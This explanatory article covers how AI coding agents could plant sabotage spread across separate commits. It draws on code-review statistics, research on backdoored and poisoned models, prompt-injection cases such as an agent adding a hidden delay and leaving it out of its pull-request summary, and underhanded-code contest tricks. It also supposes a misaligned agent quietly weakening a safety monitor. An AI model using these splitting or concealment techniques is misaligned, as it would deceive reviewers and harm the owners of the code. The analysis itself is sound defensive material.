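# Subtle sabotage inserted across separate code commits by AI coding agents

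## Commits, pull requests and code review

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits, runs and submits code over many steps with little supervision. Much like a human programmer, it works in a series of small edits, and in many projects somebody reads each edit before it joins the shared code. Cross-commit sabotage is deliberate harm that depends on two or more of those edits, each acceptable when read alone. It might produce a backdoor (a deliberately placed way to make software do what its owner did not authorise), a hidden flaw that makes a program fail, or an experiment that gives a wrong answer. Whether an agent could get each piece through review, and whether anyone would notice the sabotage, depends a good deal on how review works.

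Sabotage by AI coding agents mattered little in practice while people wrote nearly all code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI wrote 75% of new code, which human developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents started more than 40% of all pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. These figures count different things, but they all indicate that AI now produces a large share of code. At an AI laboratory, the shared code also includes programs that train and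 test the next models, so a flaw there could do more damage than one in a shopping site.

### From edit to merge

Suppose a shop's website rejects postcodes typed with a space, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent works on its own copy of the codebase. It finds the function that checks postcodes, changes two lines so that it ignores spaces, adds a test for a postcode with a space, and runs the tests. It then saves its work as a commit, which is a set of changes recorded with an author and a message such as "Accept postcodes with spaces". The version-control program, usually Git, keeps the commits in order, so anyone can look up which commit last changed a line.

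Next the agent opens a pull request, which is a request to merge one or more commits into the shared codebase. The agent usually writes the title and description too. In most large projects, opening a pull request starts a process called continuous integration, in which a separate machine builds the software with the proposed change, runs the project's automated tests and posts whether they passed. Some projects also run an AI reviewer at this stage. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes tools that read the change and its description, post comments and, in some set-ups, make further commits.

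The change then goes to code review. A reviewer opens the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Someone with permission then merges it, or the system does so automatically once the project's conditions are met. The two lines about postcodes are now part of the shared codebase, and everyone who works on it builds on them.

The reviewer of this fix sees two altered lines with a little unchanged code around them, the new test, the agent's description and the test results. The screen doesn't show the other code that uses the postcode function. If the code that calculates delivery prices relied on the space, the diff would not show it. Also missing are the commits merged last month, the outside libraries the project depends on and the settings on its servers. A reviewer can look up much of this, but has to think to do so.

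Git does not keep the prompts an agent received or the versions it tried and dropped before committing. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own data in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. Many projects also "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one. Soualhi and Suleiman found squashing in 68.62% of the pull requests in one large dataset and 42.00% in another. Anyone who later wants to trace how the code was written may find only the final version in the main history.

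### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

Suppose the shop has a page listing a customer's past orders, and the code never checks who is requesting it. If the programmer forgot the check, the omission is a bug, an honest mistake. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can exploit, because a stranger could use it to read other people's orders. If the programmer left the check out on purpose, in order to read the orders later, the same omission is a backdoor. The diff is identical in either case because it doesn't show the author's intent, which is what makes the code a backdoor.

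A reviewer who spots a flaw will ask for a fix whether or not it was deliberate. But if it was deliberate, the team ought to reread everything that author has merged, rather than just fix the line. Which they do depends on deniability, meaning how well a harmful piece of code can be explained as an honest mistake, and coding agents make many honest mistakes. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard covering more than 700 software companies. After the companies adopted agents, the share of merge requests (another name for pull requests) in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled, so one more flawed change from an agent would not stand out much.

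### Where bad intent could come from

"Intent" is an awkward word for a model, and the intent behind an agent's sabotage may not be the agent's own. The agent might have harmful goals, an attacker might have poisoned its training, or someone might have planted instructions in the material it reads.

A failure in ordinary training might leave a model with harmful goals that its developers did not choose. The model might then pursue those goals through the code it writes, for instance by weakening a program meant to monitor it. No outsider takes part, so there is no tampered file or suspicious message for an investigator to find. Researchers test for this with sabotage evaluations, which check whether a model can sabotage work and whether it does so without being told to.

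In poisoned training, the intent belongs to an attacker, who tampers with the data a model learns from or with a stored copy of the model, called a checkpoint. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis from November, covers post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a general model to work such as coding. It warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. An earlier Microsoft article, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), explains why a poisoned model is hard to catch. The model has in effect learned to do what the attacker chose when a certain trigger appears. Without the trigger it behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the hidden behaviour. The article adds that a range of safety training methods failed to remove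 such behaviour in experiments by Anthropic.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair security flaws correctly in any normal project. Given code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models still made a correct repair but added one extra line, which printed a harmless message. The trigger was the kernel code itself, which the models recognised from its file paths and style, so a defender had no secret word to search for.

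An attacker may not need to train a model to implant a hidden command in it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, was enough. In one demonstration the trigger was a change of date, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The attacker must first get write access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Advanced agents could spot the edits when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required the original weights for comparison. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the firm Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*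 that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", noting that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates. His objection seems fair, because the work shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is, or of how well the proposed defence would hold up against someone trying to beat it.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model to plant instructions. They can hide them in library files, bug reports or comments that an agent reads during a task, and the agent may obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Microsoft reported in June that it had seen attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which NVIDIA's testers wrote a library with hidden instructions for a small practice project. The instructions led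 OpenAI's Codex agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the addition out of its pull request summary. OpenAI answered that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised library already poses. Whoever controls a library can already run code through it, but here the agent made the unwanted change itself and didn't report it, so a reviewer would have had to read the diff to find it.

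AI reviewers can be deceived in the same way. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw that let text hidden from the human reviewer in a pull request's description reach the reviewer's AI agent, where it could redirect the agent. The demonstration worked only when the agent could use its tools without asking permission.

The source of the intent affects which defences help. Knowing where a model came from, and comparing it with the original, helps against poisoning. Limiting what an agent reads and what it may do helps against planted instructions. Neither helps much against a model that acquired bad goals in its developer's own training. Reading the code is useful in all three cases, because the reader need not know why the flaw is there.

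### How often nobody reviews the change

Soualhi and Suleiman's study, from October 2026, measured how often that reading leaves any trace. It covers 26,999 pull requests from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough mark of popularity. All date from June and July 2025 and were merged by the end of August. The AIDev dataset supplied 21,855 of them, all by agents, and the MOSAIC-3M dataset supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. The agents were Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Google's Jules.

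Soualhi and Suleiman studied what happens when one pull request changes both application code and deployment infrastructure, the files that control how software is tested, packaged and installed on servers. Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests did both. These tend to be larger than others, which would distort a plain comparison, so the researchers paired each one with a pull request that changed application code but no infrastructure. The two had to come from the same agent, concern a similar part of a codebase in the same family of programming languages, match in whether they changed tests, and change nearly the same number of application files. The researchers matched human pull requests in the same way, without the condition about agents. They called a merge silent if nobody except the pull request's author had left a comment or a review.

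| Pull requests | Matched pairs | Silent merges, application code only | Silent merges, code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The study's headline figures for merging "without inspection", 43.1% in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M, cover only accepted agent pull requests that changed both kinds of file (687 and 80 respectively). Across all agent pull requests, the share was 79.27% in AIDev and 49.01% in MOSAIC-3M. The effect of touching infrastructure is unclear. Pull requests that did so received somewhat more human attention in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M, though the MOSAIC-3M difference, based on 80 pairs, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a gap between agents and people is more convincing, with 45 of 80 agent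 pull requests merged without inspection, compared with 15 of 79 from people.

The study's other prominent figure, 63.7% lower odds of human review for agents' pull requests, comes from a different group of 2,232 MOSAIC-3M pull requests, submitted by people and agents without write access to the project. These were not selected for touching infrastructure. Agents' pull requests still received an outside review 63.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people's. Odds are the chance of a review divided by the chance of none, roughly 1.7 for agents and 4.8 for people. The 63.7% figure is adjusted for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity.

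Some silent merges may also have been reviewed, since a maintainer can read a short diff, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Half of the silent merges of code and infrastructure took no more than about half an hour, which is consistent with either a quick review or none. The label "outside contributor" can mislead too, because an agent's account may lack write access even when a maintainer of the project set the agent to work. Pairing can only correct for measured differences, and the purpose of each change could not be measured. AIDev had also lost the file lists for nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests in the period, so its percentages are weak evidence about that agent.

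Popular open-source projects in mid-2025 also don't represent companies in 2026. UA.News reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, the average merge request took 49% longer to get through and drew 35% more comments after agents were introduced. AI tools left 23.3% of review comments in March 2026, so people were still doing most of the reviewing, and the strain on them showed up as delays. Human attention has also become a major constraint at Anthropic, where agents' working hours overtook employees' in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

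Automated tests are not always a reliable check on agent pull requests. Between 72% and 77% of the agent pull requests that changed both code and infrastructure altered the continuous-integration files, which control what tests run and how. Soualhi and Suleiman conclude that passing the tests gives no independent assurance in these cases, because the pull request has changed how it is tested. They recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for changes to such files and require approval from at least one person other than the author.

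## How separate commits can add up to harm

Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, even when a person approves each one. Suppose a function in the shop's code calculates the price of an order and charges the customer's card. Its first line rejects any quantity below one, because an order for minus three kettles would otherwise refund the customer for kettles that nobody returned.

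Only the shopping basket and the screen where staff enter telephone orders call this function, and both reject quantities below one before they call it. An agent tidying the code therefore deletes the function's own check, with the commit message "Remove redundant quantity check". The reviewer searches for every caller, finds two, sees that both check the quantity, and approves the commit. The deleted check was redundant, as the message said, and duplicate checks do make code harder to maintain.

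Six weeks later, the shop decides to let business customers upload their orders as a spreadsheet. An agent writes a page that reads each row and passes the quantity to the charging function, which the shop has relied on for years. The diff shows the new page and its call to the charging function, but not the function itself, because this commit doesn't change it. The reviewer may remember the old check or simply expect code that charges cards to have one. Once the page goes live, a customer can upload an order for minus three kettles and receive money instead of being charged.

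| Commits in the code | Can a customer place a negative order? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| Removal of the check only | No, because both callers check |
| Spreadsheet page only | No, because the function checks |
| Both | Yes |

Programmers have long known about this kind of accident. Prohaska (2007), in *user-manual*, added a similar case to Git's manual, using text by Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer. One group of programmers changes what a function does and updates every caller, while another group, working on a separate copy, adds a new caller that assumes the old behaviour. Each copy works on its own, but Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and the result is broken. Hamano writes that "the problem isn't obvious from examination of any single commit".

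### A definition

Write S₀ for the codebase at the start, d₁ to dₙ for the commits in the order they merge, and Sᵢ for the codebase after commit i. Let H(S) be the statement that the harmful behaviour is possible in codebase S. In the shop, H(S) means that a customer can place a negative order. Cross-commit sabotage then has four conditions:

- H(S₀) is false and H(Sₙ) is true.
- No single commit would make H true if someone applied it to S₀ alone.
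- A reviewer who reads any one of the commits by itself would find it acceptable.
- Whoever is behind the commits meant H to become true.

The kettle example meets all of these except the last, so H(Sₙ) can be true even if reviewers approve every commit. Approval would rule this out if each reviewer confirmed that H was still false for the whole codebase after the change, but reviewers usually check only whether the lines in front of them do what the description claims.

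In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) worked out much of this logic for debugging. Zeller uses the word "interference" for changes that each work alone but fail together, and gives a method for finding a minimal failure-inducing set. Together, the changes in such a set make the program fail the test, but no smaller part of the set does. In the shop's case, the set is the removal and the spreadsheet page.

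Zeller also allows for tests with no clear result, because some changes can't run without others. An agent could create an empty file in one commit and put a complete backdoor into it in the next. The backdoor would need both commits, since the second edits a file the first creates. It still wouldn't count as cross-commit sabotage, because the second diff would show the whole backdoor, and no reviewer should accept it.

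### The completing commit

H is false at S₀ and true at Sₙ, so there must be a first codebase in the sequence, Sₖ, in which H is true. H was still false in Sₖ₋₁, so merging dₖ made it true, and dₖ is the completing commit. In the shop example, it is the commit for the spreadsheet page. If the two commits had merged in the opposite order, the removal would have been the completing commit, and the reviewer who searched for callers would have found one that didn't check.

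This holds however many commits the sabotage is split across. When the completing commit is reviewed, all the code the harm depends on is available, so a reviewer who fully understood that code could catch it. Splitting works because reviewers have limited time and read dₖ with a little surrounding code, rather than all of Sₖ. The kettle reviewer needed to read only one more short function, which would have taken a minute, but most commits call many functions and the reviewer had no particular reason to open that one.

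The commit that completes the harm may add no new code of its own. In Hamano's example, it is a merge that joins two correct pieces of work. The manual suggests replaying one group's commits on top of the other's before publishing them. The search for the fault would then lead to the ordinary commit that added the outdated caller, and the problem would probably be easier to understand.

Programmers rely on the same reasoning when they use Git's "bisect" command. According to Git's documentation, the user names an earlier commit without the bug and a later one with it, and the command picks commits in between for the user to test until it finds the one that introduced the bug. If each test halves the range, about ten tests are enough for 1,000 commits. But the person running the search already knows what H is, usually because something has gone wrong. Someone reviewing the completing commit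 has to think of H unprompted, out of all the harmful things the code might do.

Adding reviewers may not help much if none of them has the right knowledge. In a 2014 study summarised on the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* page, Andrew Meneely and colleagues examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes. These results are consistent with reviewers' knowledge mattering more than their number, but they are only correlations, and difficult code may attract more reviewers in the first place.

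### When no commit completes the harm

The argument assumes that H is either true or false, but some harm comes by degrees. Suppose forty commits each make the shop's pages 10 milliseconds slower, so a page that took 200 milliseconds to load now takes 600. No single commit turns a fast site into a slow one. Git's documentation suggests labelling versions "fast" and "slow" when looking for a loss of speed, so someone must choose a dividing line. If "slow" means more than 500 milliseconds, the search will identify the 31st commit, which did no more damage than the 30th or the 32nd. Its reviewer would have seen a delay of 10 milliseconds and could reasonably have let it pass. An agent could reduce the accuracy of a safety monitor in the same gradual way.

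H can also depend on things outside the codebase. The spreadsheet page might merge while a server setting keeps it switched off. The refund then becomes possible when somebody changes that setting, so no commit in the shop's repository completes the harm. An outside library might drop a check that the shop relied on. A build script, which turns source code into the finished program, might add something that the reviewed files don't contain. Whoever sabotaged xz, a widely used compression tool, spread the backdoor over several places in this way.

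The argument holds if S stands for everything that determines how the software behaves, including other repositories, build scripts and live settings. Some change must then complete the harm. But that change may be made where nobody reviews it, and in a large company, perhaps nobody has access to all of S.

### Similar problems

Underhanded code looks correct but does something harmful, and it can fit in a single commit. The diff then contains the evidence, and the reviewer misreads it. In the kettle example, the reviewers read both diffs correctly and still approved them. Reading each diff more carefully would help against underhanded code, but it wouldn't have prevented the refund unless somebody had also opened the charging function.

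Cross-commit sabotage also resembles the way people trick chatbots by splitting a dangerous request into several innocent-looking questions. In that case, the user has the bad intent and combines the answers in private, perhaps with help from other chatbots, so the company running the chatbot may never see the result. But commits must be combined in the defender's own software to do any damage, which means the defender normally has the assembled code and can read it.

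A run of honest mistakes is harder to tell apart from sabotage, because only the intent differs.

### How often honest mistakes combine

A "vulnerability-contributing commit" is a commit that helped create a vulnerability. In *When a patch goes bad* (2013), Meneely's group at RIT manually traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache HTTP Server, a program that runs websites, to 124 such commits spanning 17 years. That averages about 1.8 commits per vulnerability, although a few vulnerabilities with many commits could produce the same average. A commit was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code, as one would expect if missing context causes many of these mistakes.

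In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected records that researchers and maintainers had compiled by hand for three large projects. Each link in the table below connects one vulnerability to one commit that contributed to it.

| Project | Vulnerabilities | Links | Links per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache HTTP Server | 60 | 163 | 2.7 |
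| Chromium | 226 | 436 | 1.9 |
| Linux kernel | 885 | 1,202 | 1.4 |

Each of the 885 Linux vulnerabilities has at least one link to a commit. That leaves 317 extra links, so at most 317 of the vulnerabilities (36%) can have more than one. By these records, most Linux vulnerabilities came from a single commit. However, the researchers left out links to the first commit in the kernel's Git history, which contains all the code written before the project adopted Git.

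In contrast, the much larger study *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) found more than one contributing commit for 2,232 (60.93%) of 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects. The average was 4.71 commits and the median was 2. When there were several, the first and last were an average of 1,520 days, or about four years, apart. A reviewer who checked only the past month's commits would therefore miss many of the earlier contributions. Reading the current code would work better, since any old change that still matters still affects that code. But people overlooked these flaws for a long time, and half of them survived for at least 511 days after the last contributing commit.

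Iannone and colleagues traced the commits with a program that started from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and used Git to find which earlier commits had last changed the lines the fix deleted. If the fix only added lines, the program usually checked the lines around them. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 376 links between fixes and earlier commits and judged 254 (68%) to be correct. Many of the errors occurred because the fix also contained unrelated work, so the program picked out commits that had nothing to do with the vulnerability. A single false link can make a vulnerability caused by one commit appear to have been caused by two.

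Other automatic methods have the same weakness. *Back to the Roots* (Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve of them on Java projects and found that at most 60% of the commits each method identified were the right ones. Using machine learning to combine the methods raised this to 80%.

A more basic reason not to treat 61% as the share of vulnerabilities that work like the kettle refund is that several commits can contribute to a vulnerability without having to combine. SQL injection, in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command, had an average of 18.36 contributing commits in Iannone and colleagues' data. Developers tended to repeat the same mistake in many places, and one case, in the website software Exponent CMS, had 205. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux vulnerability with five contributing commits over eight years, where the Bluetooth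 drivers for several manufacturers' devices each lacked a check. Any one of those commits would have left a hole by itself. Since the counts include such cases, the share of vulnerabilities that needed two or more commits is probably well below 61%, though these figures can't show how far below.

Some single commits hide several steps. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reports a manual check of 23 large commits associated with vulnerabilities. Many were complex and well reviewed, and programmers had often written a feature as a series of patches, then squashed them into one commit. The flaw may have developed over several revisions that the commit history shows as one.

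### Why the pattern does not show intent

Suppose an investigator finds that a vulnerability came from two commits, each of which looked fine. How strongly this suggests sabotage depends on how often accidental vulnerabilities also involve several commits. Assume for illustration that one vulnerability in 1,000 is deliberate, and that every deliberate one involves several commits. If 61% of accidental ones do too, the chance of sabotage rises to about 1 in 610. If only 20% do, it rises to about 1 in 200. In both cases, an investigator who treated the pattern as proof would nearly always mistake an accident for sabotage.

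A commit's apparent purpose doesn't show whether its author intended harm either. Iannone and colleagues found that developers mostly contributed to vulnerabilities during maintenance, such as fixing bugs, and often when they had a heavy workload. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (2025) examines cases in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, where even the fix for one vulnerability introduced another. An honest author and a saboteur would both be likely to write a harmless-sounding message such as "Remove redundant quantity check".

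With human programmers, an investigator might ask whether the same person wrote both commits. A shared author is weaker evidence when one model writes most of the code. If Claude makes 80% of Anthropic's commits, in line with its share of the merged code, two commits picked at random would both be Claude's about 64% of the time. A record of the agent's session, if the company kept one, could be more useful. It might show that the agent opened the charging function and saw that the check was gone before it wrote the spreadsheet page. Even then, the agent might not have realized what the missing check meant.

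## Code written to look innocent: the underhanded programming contests

The best public examples of underhanded code come from contests in which programmers compete to hide a flaw in a program that looks honest.

Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest eight times between 2005 and 2015. Each year he set a simple task and a way the program should secretly fail at it. Entrants wrote the program in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. According to the contest's *FAQ*, the idea came from a 2004 contest to write a vote-counting program that went wrong only on election day, so that testing wouldn't reveal the fault. Craver thinks the entries show a need for more code review.

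| Year | What the program should do | What it secretly does |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Process an image, for instance by smoothing it | Hides a fingerprint in the image |
| 2006 | Count words | Runs far more slowly on some computers |
| 2007 | Encrypt files | Encrypts a small share of them weakly |
| 2008 | Black out parts of an image | Leaves those parts recoverable |
| 2009 | Route airline luggage | Misroutes a bag if a clerk types a certain comment |
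| 2013 | Measure how closely two users of a social network are linked | Gives one user access to strangers |
| 2014 | Monitor users of a messaging service | Tips off the users it monitors |
| 2015 | Check that a nuclear warhead is real | Accepts a fake |

### What the judges rewarded

The scoring rules in Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) are typical. Short, readable programs earned more points. Craver had explained after the first Underhanded C Contest that readers trust such programs more because a large program has more places to hide things. Tricks of perception, such as replacing the digit 1 with the letter l, counted as much as technical ones. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so the judges could first read the program without knowing the trick.

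Programs also earned points for looking innocent under syntax colouring. Most code editors show comments in one colour and quoted text in another, which would expose tricks such as a working instruction disguised as a comment.

The flaw also had to look like an honest mistake if someone found it. In 2009 the Underhanded C Contest favoured misbehaviour that was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". Sam Blackburn won that year with a luggage program that replaced swear words in the clerk's comments with milder versions from a list. The list was missing a comma, so C joined two entries into one replacement that was too long. The extra letters could spill into the part of the record that marked it for deletion. A clerk could therefore lose a passenger's bag by typing "damn" in the comment.

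Both the programmer and the clerk needed an innocent explanation. Another 2009 entry let the clerk type database commands into the comment field. Craver thought the programmer could plausibly deny intending the flaw, but the clerk could not plausibly deny intending the comment, because it would look like an attack to anyone who read the records later.

### The redaction program of 2008

The 2008 task was to black out rectangles in an image, as an office might redact names in a scanned document before publishing it. John Meacham's 55-line program won from a field of more than 100, as Craver reported in *2008 Winners* (2009).

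The program worked on a type of image file that stores colours as written numbers, usually from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). It replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a zero. The rectangle turns black on the screen, because 0, 00 and 000 all mean zero, but the file still shows how many digits each number had. White paper, stored as 255, becomes 000, while black ink, stored as 0, stays as 0. Someone who opens the file as text can count the zeros and recover a rough picture of the hidden words, even though a reader of the code would assume that the program destroys them.

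The code openly shows what it does, but a reader can miss the leak by assuming that the number of digits in the file format carries no information. In a comment on the results, Meacham claimed "great plausible deniability" for the entry, because handling one character at a time avoided a problem with a standard C function. A version without the leak would have been more complicated, so an honest programmer might well have written the same code. A tester could have exposed the leak by blacking out two different documents and comparing the output files, but would first have had to suspect that a black rectangle could still contain information.

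### Åkesson's warhead detector

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, sponsored the 2015 contest. According to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, no standards existed at the time for writing or reviewing code that verifies disarmament.

In the contest's story, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads and want proof that each warhead is real. Neither will show the other a full scan, which would reveal secrets of its weapon designs. Instead, a program compares the scan with a trusted reference and outputs only yes or no. The scan is a gamma-ray spectrum, a list of how many rays the detector counted at each energy. Plutonium produces peaks at known energies.

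Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. In *Faking Fissile Material* (2016), he invites readers to look for the flaw before he explains it. The program follows steps that a specialist would recognise: it checks that the warhead gives off enough radiation in total, smooths both spectra to remove noise, and uses a standard formula to compare their shapes.

The flaw involves float_t, the program's name for a type of number. C programs put definitions that several files need in a shared "header" file, and Åkesson's header defines float_t as an 8-byte number. The file that prepares the spectra includes this header, but the file that compares them instead includes C's standard mathematics header, which usually defines float_t as a 4-byte number. The compiler, which turns C code into a working program, processes each file separately, so it doesn't detect the mismatch.

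The comparison therefore receives 8-byte numbers and reads them as 4-byte ones. It reads the expected number of values at half their actual size, so it covers only the first half of the spectrum. Åkesson explains that each 8-byte number turns into a zero and a distorted value that grows roughly as the eighth root of the original. A peak 100 times as high as another appears less than twice as high, so the comparison still depends on the positions of the peaks but hardly on their heights.

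A cheating country could put a little real material in a fake to produce peaks in the right places, then satisfy the check on the total by adding another material that emits radiation in the half of the spectrum the comparison ignores. Åkesson tried this with 1,000 simulated fakes, each containing 10% of the correct material. Many failed, but the country would need only one design that worked. One that Åkesson shows in detail would pass at any threshold up to 0.72, and Åkesson's documentation for the code recommended 0.6.

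The flaw therefore lies in the mismatch between the files. Each file makes sense under its own definition of float_t, and a reviewer who read only the comparison file would see a correct formula and an ordinary library. The judges received all the files together, so the entry is an example of underhanded code in a single submission. If a project had merged the two files in separate commits, the second commit would have completed the flaw, and its reviewer would have had to open the header to notice the mismatch.

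Craver's *2013 Winners* (2014) describes a similar flaw in Alex Olson's winning entry, which had 54 lines in two files. One file set aside space for a small number to record whether a user's account was valid, but the other wrote a number that took up more space, overwriting the neighbouring value, which held the distance between two users. Someone with no friends on the network could then choose a username beginning with three exclamation marks and count as everybody's close friend. A runner-up in Craver's *2014 Winners* (2015) also relied on two files that arranged the same data differently in memory. Contest winners are hand-picked, so these cases can't show how common such flaws are in real sabotage, but they give reviewers of C code a good reason to check what each file assumes about the others.

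Weaker entries show what experienced readers tend to notice. About a third of the 2015 entries used NaN ("not a number"), a value that can result from dividing zero by zero. A test of whether NaN is less than a number is always false, so a program that rejects scores below a threshold will accept it. A division with no check for zero stands out to a C programmer, who Craver writes would find it "a bit like watching a toddler playing with a steak knife", and this is partly why few of these entries came close to winning.

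### Contests in other languages

Other programmers copied the idea. In 2014, Adam Caudill announced a contest for encryption code, which he describes in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest* (2015). The Rust Community Team's *Announcing the First Underhanded Rust Contest* (2016) invited entrants to hide flaws in Rust code, though the language is designed to prevent many accidental security bugs.

The most informative of the later contests used Solidity, a language for programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. The 2022 task was to write a currency exchange that looked fair but was open to manipulation. In Tynan Richards's winning entry, the administrator could raise the exchange's fee, but had to give seven days' notice so that investors could withdraw their money. One statement called two functions, the first to collect what the administrator had earned at the old fee and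 the second to set the new fee. Programmers expect such calls to run from left to right, as they usually do in Solidity, but in this kind of statement they run from right to left. The new fee therefore applied immediately, and since it had no upper limit, the administrator could take everything in the exchange.

Solidity's manual documents this behaviour. Even so, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) reports that none of the judges found the trick without the entrant's explanation, although they all knew the program contained one. They did find seven lesser weaknesses in the same code. Duncan Townsend, one of the judges, wrote that a good unit test, which checks one small part of a program, would have caught the flaw. So would a fuzzer, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

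The 2024 contest went less well, with eight submissions, of which four were valid and one won a prize, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* (Mehta, 2024). The theme was a new and little-used feature of Ethereum, and the judges disagreed about whether the poor turnout meant that the feature was safe. Patrick Collins, one of the judges, observed that bizarre design choices are usually the first clue to a hidden bug. But some are clever optimisations, and a reviewer has to know the system well to tell the difference.

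### Limits of the evidence

The contest judges knew that something was wrong, whereas a reviewer of a routine pull request has much less reason to search, which makes the judges' failures more striking. But the results pages describe the best entries from dozens, and nobody published the share of entries that fooled the judges on a first reading. Entrants in 2015 also had three months to polish one small program of their own design, while an agent has to carry out somebody else's task in a codebase it didn't design.

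In other ways, sabotage could be easier in a real project. The contest penalised long programs, whereas a large codebase gives a saboteur plenty of room. Bad code might also attract less attention among thousands of ordinary lines than in a 60-line program that a panel of experts is studying.

Above all, an entry was a single submission without a project history. The judges couldn't look up why a line had changed, compare it with an earlier version or reread the entrant's other work. The flaw didn't have to survive months of edits by other people, and entrants didn't have to get their programs accepted piece by piece. NTI describes the aim as malicious code that "could pass informal code review". The contests are good evidence that skilled people can write such code, but they provide no direct evidence about sabotage across commits or about AI agents.

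### Deniability

The contest judges decided by intuition whether a flaw would pass for a mistake. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) gives a stricter account based on how the trigger leads to the harm.

An *intentional backdoor* has an explicit path from the trigger to the harmful behaviour, such as a line that lets in anyone who types a certain password. Somebody must have written that line on purpose, even if the manufacturer later calls it a leftover from testing. In a *deniable backdoor*, the path looks like a bug, but non-technical evidence suggests that the author meant it. An *accidental vulnerability* also looks like a bug, but nothing suggests intent. Thomas and Francillon conclude that no technical test can distinguish a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability.

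An investigator therefore has to look at the circumstances. The version history can show when the code was added and under whose name, although the name may be false, as it was in a failed 2003 attempt to put a backdoor in Linux. The investigator can also ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon admit that such arguments rely on human intuition and can't prove intent. By their definitions, the kettle refund would be an accidental vulnerability until somebody found evidence of intent, such as a message in which the author planned it.

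Thomas and Francillon applied their scheme to eleven real backdoors, mostly simple ones such as secret passwords in internet routers, and found that none was deniable. This result probably reflects which backdoors people recognise more than which ones exist, because people would record a successful deniable backdoor as an ordinary vulnerability.

### How repeated mistakes weaken an excuse

One way to measure a flaw's deniability is to divide the chance that a saboteur would produce it by the chance that an honest author would. If the result is 1, the flaw is perfectly deniable, and finding it should not change anyone's opinion of the author. Common mistakes come closest to a ratio of 1. Two entrants in the 2007 Underhanded C Contest submitted the same flaw, a misuse of a popular trick for swapping two values, and Craver judged it deniable because honest programmers often misuse the trick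 too.

Most flaws will be at least a little more likely from a saboteur than from an honest author, so the evidence of sabotage grows with each flaw. Suppose the odds that an author is a saboteur start at 1 to 1,000, and that each flaw is three times as likely under sabotage as under honest error. If the flaws are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three. After *n* flaws the odds are 3ⁿ to 1,000, and the probability of sabotage is 3ⁿ / (1,000 + 3ⁿ).

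| Flaws found | Odds of sabotage | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 1,000 | 69% |

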